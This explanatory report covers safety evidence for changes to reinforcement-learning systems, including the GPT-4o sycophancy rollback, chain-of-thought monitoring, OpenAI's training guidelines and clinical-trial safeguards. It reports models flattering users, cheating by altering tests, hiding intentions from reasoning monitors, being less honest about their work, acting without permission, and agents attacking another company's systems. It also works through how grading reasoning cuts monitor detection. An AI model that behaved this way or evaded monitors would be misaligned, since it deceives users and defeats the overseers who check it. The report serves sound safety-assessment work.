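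The update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so this signal could favour flattery. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

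The formula for the best policy makes that account plausible. In an invented example, the reference model flatters the user 20% of the time, β is 0.1, and the combined reward for a flattering reply is 0.2 points lower than for an honest one. The trained model then flatters 3% of the time. Four changes each raise the reward for flattery by 0.1 points. One change alone would bring the rate to 8%, which a reviewer might accept in return for a gain elsewhere. Two would bring it to 20%, three to 40% and all four to 65%.

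OpenAI had four kinds of check in place before release:

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No measure of sycophancy |
| Hands-on use by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
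| A/B test on a small share of users | Ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

The A/B test was weak evidence because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to flatter would be expected to do well in both training and the test. In other systems too, when a developer adds a reward signal, any test based on that signal stops being an independent check.

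The expert testers did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' subjective doubts and the good numbers. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o and was researching related problems, but it had not turned any of that work into a test that a new version had to pass.

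By Sunday, early use had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI reported in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the update had badly affected one in 10,000 of them, that would have been 50,000 people.

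OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It said it would block releases over hallucination (making things up), deception, or problems with reliability or personality, even when the evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. It also planned an optional early test phase for some releases and promised to announce small updates and their known limitations.

OpenAI acted on this kind of evidence in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after comparing it with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Citing a Wall Street Journal article, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the new model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more often went ahead without permission. OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model with further reinforcement learning.

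That comparison worked because OpenAI already had tests for deception and for exceeding permission. But in July 2026, it had reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways its pre-release tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

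### Why rewarding the written reasoning can hide behaviour

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and answers. A safety case can therefore include the claim that a monitor would detect a model planning something harmful. That claim depends on the training configuration, because training can change what the model writes without changing what it does.

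In a hypothetical example, a model solves programming tasks and sometimes cheats by altering the tests. The reference model cheats on 2% of tasks, and 90% of the time it first states its intention in its reasoning. Cheating earns 0.2 points more than honest work, and β is 0.1. The developer can hide the reasoning from the grader, or let the grader read it and deduct 0.3 points whenever the model admits there to cheating.

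| Behaviour of the best policy | Grader can't see the reasoning | Grader penalises admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats and writes so | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| Cheats without writing so | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| All cheating | 13.1% | 2.1% |

Grading the reasoning reduces cheating in this example, but it also reduces the share of cheating caught by a monitor that reads the reasoning, from 90% to 31%. The developer would see the detected rate fall from 11.8% to 0.7% and might conclude that the problem had almost gone, although the true rate is now three times the detected rate.

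### The accidental grading of reasoning

OpenAI's policy is not to grade the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. In May 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and some versions of its Instant and mini models. It had built a system to detect such grading and applied it to earlier training runs. The company found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

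Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, saw a draft of the disclosure and published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (each the complete record of one attempt at a task). The review also mentions an earlier accident at Anthropic that exposed the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

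OpenAI had two main pieces of evidence that the accident did little harm. Graders that saw the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that did not, and a general measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on that measure.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion, and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident had caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. If the model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and the grader marked it down only in those, the penalty would apply to 1.5 of every 100,000 trajectories. That is too few to change the average score or the general measure, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood Research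 put the chance that the training had suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%.

Comparing the graders could not rule out such an effect. Two graders that can't see the reasoning may disagree on 3% of cases just because their instructions differ slightly, so an extra disagreement of 1% would not show. Redwood Research asked for a more informative number: the average change in reward when the grader can see the reasoning, divided by the reward's standard deviation during training. A developer can estimate this number for a new grader from a trial run.

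The amount of training also matters, because a very weak pressure can have a visible effect if it lasts long enough. When OpenAI deliberately graded the reasoning in experiments, the reasoning kept the properties that OpenAI measured. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any released model had. Redwood Research found this convincing for those properties, but pointed out that others, such as the rare mention of a harmful goal, may change at a different speed.

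Redwood Research describes two ways a model's reasoning can become less informative even if graders never see it. The effects of rewarding final answers can spill over into the reasoning, and a new model trained on an older model's output may copy its habits. A developer could therefore weaken the monitor by changing only the reward for answers or only the source of the training examples.

More recent results suggest this is a trend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how well a model can solve problems without writing reasoning and how far it can control what it writes. Both abilities make monitoring harder. Better base models and some architecture changes improved the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect, but expects monitoring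 to become harder as it trains more intelligent models.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report released with it, is consistent with this. In some tests the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning, according to extracts quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz concludes that the monitoring has little value where it matters most, or soon will, though he accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage. The developer therefore has to measure the monitor's detection rate again after every change to the reinforcement learning.

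### What OpenAI now asks for before training continues

Most published work on safety cases for advanced AI is about whole models, not changes to them. However, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a 2024 proposal, counts fine-tuning as part of development and argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. OpenAI moved in this direction after July 2026, when a group of its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test.

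In August the company put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold so that it could first run smaller training experiments, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Small experiments are a sensible start, but they can mislead. The harmful reply rose from 2.5% after 100 updates to 34% after 500, so the developer also needs tests at intervals during the full run.

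The following month, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI describes as an "aspirational north star".

The fullest account of the operating rules outside OpenAI's own post is in Chinese, in Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the financial news site Wallstreetcn. The argument has to cover three things: training that avoids rewarding bad behaviour, containment of the model, and live monitoring. Several of the rules would apply directly to a changed training configuration:

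- Another member of the team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it.
- The senior reviewers include the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
- The team prepares a plan to pause all the affected runs at once if a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the argument.
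- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time.

Two further guidelines address the problems with written reasoning. The first is that automated graders should not see it, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains. The second, according to Ifeng's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), is that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, so that they can remove its influence. Without such records, a developer who finds a fault in one model can't tell which later models may have learned it.

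The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers those stages. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external use. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it is less sure of the model's alignment. As the model gains access to more people and tools, the safety argument has to depend more on alignment. The same hyperparameter change can therefore require more evidence at the later stages than during research.

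### When a changed model needs a new risk report

The law requires less detail. *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how OpenAI intends to comply with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Both are separate from the EU rules on high-risk systems. The framework covers four kinds of severe risk: cyberattacks, biological, chemical and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model.

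For each model in scope, OpenAI records why it considers the risk acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that justification may no longer hold, and it also writes a report. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification, it will reassess the risk and update the report as appropriate. One example it gives is further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities.

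OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. Between full assessments, it may run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model.

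These rules could miss a change that alters a model's behaviour but not its abilities. For example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 might make the model give harmful replies that it could always have written. The general rule would require a new assessment if the recorded justification relied on the model refusing to give those replies. The six-monthly check would not require one, because it can end once OpenAI finds that capabilities are unchanged. The GPT-4o update probably would not have required a new assessment under either rule, since ordinary flattery is far from the influence operations and election interference that OpenAI lists under harmful manipulation.

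A loss of monitorability is easier to fit in, because the middle tier of OpenAI's scale for loss of control describes a model that can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought. If new reinforcement learning gave a model that ability, its capabilities would have changed, and the old justification would no longer hold. However, OpenAI describes most of this scale as exploratory and may revise the tiers.

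OpenAI has since proposed common rules for all developers, under which a company would have to show adequate safeguards before its models exceed agreed limits. An AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that the first check would be on monitorability and that the exact threshold is still undecided. OpenAI proposes to measure progress using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A base model's perplexity is fixed before reinforcement learning begins, so it can't reflect a change of reward, algorithm or β.

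### Whether these documents amount to safety cases

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) aim to rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. They say a safety case is about whether a system is safe to deploy in a given context. By that definition, OpenAI's training guidelines are at most part of a safety case, because they leave out deployment. Much of their content is also a list of precautions, but a safety case needs an argument that the precautions are enough and, for a changed model, an explanation of which earlier evidence still applies.

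Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism. He considers the list good and far better than current practice, but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries that a list of known risks offers no protection against a risk nobody has thought of. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Counting such attempts would help in judging a change, as counting a run-time shield's interventions does.

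David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI releases before leaving the company in October 2026. He objects to releasing models in stages and correcting problems as they appear, which he says "guarantees periodic failures". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'* reports his view that AI laboratories should work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He also argues that current tests can't guarantee how a model will behave after release.

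OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make its arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, which it attributes to the new and complex behaviour that emerges at each level of capability. It expects the guidelines to change. It also defends releasing in stages, citing the model for long tasks, whose failures were found during limited internal use.

The defence is reasonable but incomplete. A small internal trial can reveal behaviour that no existing test measures, and it exposes fewer people than a public release. But the defence justifies the next stage only if the developer can stop in time and the worst failure in the trial is tolerable. The GPT-4o update met the first condition, since OpenAI could restore the old version within about a day. That condition fails if a model attacks another company's systems during a test, because the damage is done by the time the alert arrives.

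Outside reviewers could make the argument more credible. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to complement its safety cases. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will send six people for four months to examine claims, such as the claim that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its safeguards. Apollo will have access to training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions in training. It can publish its conclusions and limitations, though OpenAI may remove confidential evidence.

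Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of reviewers but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them the same access as employees, and that these agreements give them less. Several new models could also appear during a four-month review, since GPT-6.1 Astra was due within weeks of its predecessor. Apollo's finding about incentives would apply to the rewards and graders it examined, and OpenAI would need to show that a later training run used the same ones.

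## Assembling the evidence and releasing the change

An outside assessor can judge a changed system only on what the developer hands over, so the developer needs to put together a file that someone who took no part in the work can check. The developer then needs to release the new policy in stages, because some faults appear only in service.

### What goes into the file

Seven items matter most:

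- The exact difference between the old and new configurations. A setting that nobody noticed changing can do more harm than the intended edit.
- The reason for the change. Repairing a known fault justifies more risk than raising the reward a little.
- The claims in the safety case that the change affects, and why the others still hold.
- Test and verification results for the exact policy that will enter service.
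- Every candidate that the developer trained and rejected, since the number of candidates decides how strict the final test has to be.
- The remaining doubts, such as a rare situation that the simulator models badly.
- The conditions for withdrawal, fixed before release so that nobody can relax them once failures occur.

For the first item, Ribeiro and colleagues list documents that an applicant in aviation should add to the usual software paperwork. These include the network's weights and layers, the hyperparameters, any second network that judges actions, and the contents of the replay buffer (the store of past experience that some algorithms learn from). The same algorithm with the same settings can produce a different policy from different stored experience, so the settings alone don't fully describe how the developer trained the policy. Ribeiro and colleagues also ask for the simulator's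 code and evidence that someone has tested it.

Their last document is an analysis of how long the policy takes to choose an action. If a vehicle makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and a larger network needs 0.12 seconds, every action will arrive late on the real vehicle, even if the new policy works well in a simulator that waits for each action.

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) adds the seeds, the code versions and, for a system that keeps learning, every policy update with the data used to make it. It warns that some of this is hard to reconstruct later. For example, an operating-system update may force a code change that makes it hard to work out how likely the algorithm had been to choose a particular action.

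The file should also compare the risk of releasing the new policy with the risk of keeping the old one. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that not updating can be more dangerous if the old system has a critical flaw. They recommend deciding early what evidence the change will need, while the developer can still alter the tools that produce it. A team that discovers after training that its simulator can't repeat a scenario exactly can no longer compare the two policies on identical missions.

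### Reward Reports and the history of changes

A file about one change contains little about the changes before it. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose a document that the developer updates for as long as the system is in use. Its six sections cover basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, the implementation, the evaluation and the plans for maintenance.

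The maintenance section contains a changelog, which records when each update happened, what prompted it and what the team learned. The section also lists events that require a new review, such as a safety metric crossing a set threshold. Gilbert and colleagues regard the changelog as the main difference between their format and other machine learning documentation, which usually describes a model at one moment.

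Two of their questions are especially useful to a safety assessor. The first is which "engineering tricks", such as how the developer scales the inputs or chooses the starting parameters, have a surprisingly strong effect on performance. Gilbert and colleagues include such details because small changes in implementation can shift behaviour substantially. The second is which measures the designers used to tune the system, including any that aren't in the reward. The assessor can no longer treat those measures as independent checks.

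They also wrote an example for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022. The example's questions include how often Meta will retrain the language model, which outputs would make the designers take the chatbot offline, and who can veto its public operation.

A Reward Report works best as a history that accompanies the evidence file, so that an assessor can compare the new policy with the one originally approved as well as with the last release. It can't replace the file. Gilbert and colleagues designed it mainly to make developers accountable for their systems' effects on society, and their template has no entry for seeds or the number of candidates and doesn't require an argument that the updated system is safe.

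### Minimum evidence for each kind of change

The table combines the research and guidance discussed so far, but it is not a standard. It applies to systems whose failure could injure someone. In every row except the last, the policy is frozen when it enters service.

| Change | Records and analysis | Tests before release | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hyperparameter | Complete old and new settings; the claims that depend on the setting | Full test of the new policy on fresh scenarios, including rare situations; a new proof if the safety case relies on one | Run without control, then limited release |
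| New algorithm | The same, plus the reasons for choosing it and the conditions of any theorem it relies on | The same, plus a search for the new policy's own weaknesses | The same, with a longer limited release |
| New action set | Hazard analysis of each new action; restated safety properties; evidence that the simulator models the new actions | Full test, plus a check that the run-time shield recognises each new action | The same, with supervised trials before the limited release |
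| System that retrains itself | The rule for updates and the limits on them; a copy of every policy and its data | Many seeds, each tested separately; an automatic acceptance test for every update | Limited release, then permanent monitoring and a fallback that doesn't learn |

### How to spot a weak file

The easiest weakness to spot in a file is that it contains only average scores, which can hide rare collisions. The assessor should ask for the number of runs and failures behind each safety claim, and for records of the worst runs.

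Training with a single seed is enough if the safety case covers only a thoroughly tested frozen policy, but not if it claims that the configuration reliably produces safe policies. If the released policy used seed 17, the assessor should ask whether other seeds were tried first and what results they gave.

It is hard to tell from the results alone whether the developer had already used some of the test scenarios in the hyperparameter search. The assessor can compare the scenario identifiers in the final test with those in the search records, and check that the developer chose the policy before the final test began. The assessor can also check the computing records. If they show 60 training runs and the file mentions three candidates, the developer has to account for the other 57.

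Developers can easily miss changes to default settings. Suppose a developer lowers the discount factor and, on the same day, installs a new version of the training library. The new version scales rewards by default, which in this case doubles them. The developer's settings file shows the lower discount factor but not the change in reward scale. A cap on the constraint multiplier that used to be high enough may now be too low.

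To prevent this, the file should list every setting the training program used, including the defaults, and the version of every library. The developer can also retrain the old configuration with the new library, using several seeds. If those policies behave differently from earlier ones, the discount factor can't be the only cause.

An assessor with little time can still load the stored policy, rerun a random sample of the reported test missions with their recorded seeds and check whether the results match. A mismatch suggests that the developer tested a different policy or used a different simulator.

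### Running the new policy without control

Release can begin with the old policy still in control, so the new policy's actions pose no risk. The new policy receives the same sensor readings, and the software records what it would have done. This setup, often called shadow mode, can expose faults that did not appear in simulation, such as a sensor that reports in different units or an action that arrives too late. It also shows how often the run-time shield would have blocked the new policy.

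The engineers should examine the disagreements between the policies one by one, starting with those where the new choice looks most dangerous. Even a low rate of disagreement can mean that most missions contain one. If the policies differ at random on 2% of decisions and a mission has 200 decisions, about 98% of missions contain at least one difference.

Shadow mode cannot show where the new policy's choices would lead. If the new policy would have turned left at step 40 but the old one drove straight on, every later reading comes from a place the new policy might never have reached. A shadow run can therefore provide good reasons to reject a policy, but only weak reasons to trust one. Those reasons are even weaker when the new policy uses an action that the old one never takes, because the run cannot show that action's results.

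Shadow runs are also harder to use with systems that keep learning. PPO, for example, is meant to learn from actions that its current policy chose, so a shadow copy that learns from the old policy's actions won't develop as it would if it were in control. The developer can freeze the copy during the shadow run, but then the run doesn't test how the copy learns.

### Limited release and the threshold for withdrawal

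In the next stage, the new policy controls a few vehicles or serves a few users. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a phased release because developers may be unable to determine in advance the full effect of changing a learned component. This stage has to last longer than the slowest harm takes to appear, which means more than a day for the ventilator controller.

A phased release also puts several versions into service at once, and Bloomfield and colleagues say the developer has to make sure they interact safely. Suppose vehicles with the old policy keep to the left when they meet in an aisle, and those with the new policy keep to the right. A fleet using only one of the policies would be safe, but an old vehicle and a new one would steer into each other, and tests with only the new policy would not reveal this.

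The developer should set the withdrawal threshold by calculating how often it would lead to the wrong decision. If the old policy fails once in 1,000 missions and the limited release covers 3,000, an equally safe new policy would fail about three times.

| Withdraw at | Chance of withdrawing an equally safe policy | Chance of keeping one that fails three times as often |
|---|---|---|
| 6 failures | 8% | 12% |
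| 8 failures | 1% | 32% |

If the old policy is still safe to use, withdrawing a good new policy only causes a delay, so the lower threshold is usually better. Severe failures need a separate rule, and a single serious injury should be enough to stop the release.

Shield interventions are more frequent than failures, so they can give an earlier warning. If the shield normally intervenes on 2% of missions, 500 missions should produce about 10 interventions, and a policy that needs it twice as often would produce about 20. The developer can then withdraw the policy before anyone is hurt, provided someone has the authority to do so immediately.

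### When returning to the old policy fails

The developer can return to the old policy quickly only if it is ready to run. That requires a copy of the whole package, including the input scaling, the formula that converts outputs to movements, the shield settings and the library versions. If the developer restores the old network but leaves the new action scale in place, they create a third system that nobody has tested. Rehearsing the rollback before release would reveal this kind of mistake.

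Even a complete copy of the old software may not restore the old level of safety. Luo and colleagues note that rolling back a robot's software doesn't repair an object that the robot has damaged. Grippers also wear and calibration drifts over time. Hardware changes are a bigger problem, because if the developer fitted a stronger gripper along with the new policy, the old policy may crush objects it used to hold safely. Technicians would have to refit the old gripper before rolling back, unless the developer had certified the old policy with the stronger gripper before release.

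Stored data can change much faster than hardware. Suppose a vehicle keeps learning from a replay buffer of 5,000 steps, the size used in the navigation study by Amir and colleagues, and adds a step every 0.1 seconds. Data from a new policy will replace the whole buffer in just over eight minutes. If the developer then restores the old policy and lets it continue learning, it will train on data the new policy collected and may soon behave differently from the version that passed the tests. The developer should therefore save the buffer together with the policy, or switch learning off after restoring the old policy.

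People also adapt to the new policy. Warehouse staff who have got used to vehicles that stop early may walk closer to them, and the old policy, which stops later, would then be more dangerous than it was before the change. Finally, if the developer replaced the old policy because of a fault, returning to it brings the fault back, so a slower, more cautious fallback policy is the better choice.

### Two clinical trials with a fixed learning algorithm

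The most detailed public account of such safeguards in use is *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), which covers trials of two health apps. Oralytics encouraged 79 dental patients to brush their teeth well, and MiWaves aimed to reduce cannabis use among 122 young adults. In both trials, a reinforcement learning algorithm decided twice a day whether to send each participant a prompt. It updated its policy weekly in Oralytics and daily in MiWaves.

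The researchers fixed the algorithm before the trial and let it keep updating the policy. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* that trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health have to register their design in advance, including any algorithm that forms part of the treatment. If the researchers changed the algorithm partway through, other scientists couldn't tell exactly which treatment the trial had tested. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), this often applies to the hyperparameters too, and changing them during a trial would invalidate its results.

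The algorithm therefore has to run for months without adjustment. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) gives the example of MiWaves, whose designers avoided the convergence problems of more complex methods by choosing a simple learning method with updates they could calculate exactly by formula. The Oralytics team ran a pilot with ten participants in spring 2023, before the main trial began that September.

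The Oralytics and MiWaves teams sorted possible problems into three levels. Red problems could harm a participant's experience or ruin the data, yellow ones stopped the algorithm from learning or personalising its choices, and green ones needed only a written record for later analysis. The checks for red problems covered too many or too few prompts and probabilities outside set limits. Oralytics staff made these checks by hand, while MiWaves automated them and sent emails.

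Those red checks never found a problem, but plenty of other things went wrong.

| Trial | What went wrong | What happened meanwhile | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | As more people joined, the algorithm made too many requests for data and some went unanswered | The algorithm stored the affected records but didn't learn from them | Made the requests more efficient |
| Oralytics | The algorithm crashed on two occasions | Phones used the latest schedule they had saved, which covered 70 days | Restarted it, and it was available the next day |
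| Oralytics | The algorithm lost its database connection three times | The system chose prompts at random, with a probability of 0.5 | Restarted the database, without finding the cause |
| Oralytics | The central software didn't wait for every schedule | Some participants got blank schedules | Fixed it the next business day |
| MiWaves | Staff removed fraudulent participants, but the algorithm still counted them | Some participants got the decision meant for someone else | Fixed it within a day |
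| MiWaves | The server ran out of memory during a daily update | The algorithm kept using the previous policy | Completed the update the next day |
| MiWaves | Data went missing when participants changed time zone and missed a check-in | The algorithm left out those decisions, under 3% of the total | Left the fault in place during the trial |

Most of the faults were in the flow of data between programs, not in the learning method. When the schedules were blank, the algorithm was working correctly, so its own checks could not reveal the problem. Staff noticed it on a dashboard that showed which prompts the phones had scheduled. A developer should therefore monitor what reaches the patient or the motor as well as what the policy chooses.

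Returning to the previous MiWaves policy worked because the software adopted new parameters only after an update finished, so the update interrupted by the crash never took effect. The previous policy was also only a day old, and nothing else had changed.

Choosing at random was a reasonable fallback because an unnecessary prompt does little harm. Doing so would be dangerous on a ventilator, where the fallback would have to be a conservative setting or control by a clinician.

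Trella, Zhang and colleagues report that, despite the safeguards, an engineering fault caused the data of seven Oralytics participants to be saved incorrectly, leaving only the other 72 participants' data to analyse. Losing usable data is a red problem under the trials' own definition.

Code can also change while the algorithm stays fixed. During MiWaves, the developers added a flag for active participants and a label for the time of day, which the algorithm used in its decisions. The learning rule stayed the same, but its inputs changed, so an assessor would need the code versions to tell which decisions came before the change.

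Neither trial replaced its algorithm during the trial, so the two provide evidence about monitoring and fallbacks but not about how safely a team can change the learning method. The researchers make such changes between trials, and they designed Oralytics to produce useful data for the next version. The algorithm recorded the probability of each choice and kept it away from 0 and 1. If the limits were 0.2 and 0.8, no single decision could count more than five times when the researchers estimate how a different policy would have performed. Without limits, a decision with a probability of 0.001 could count up to 1,000 times.
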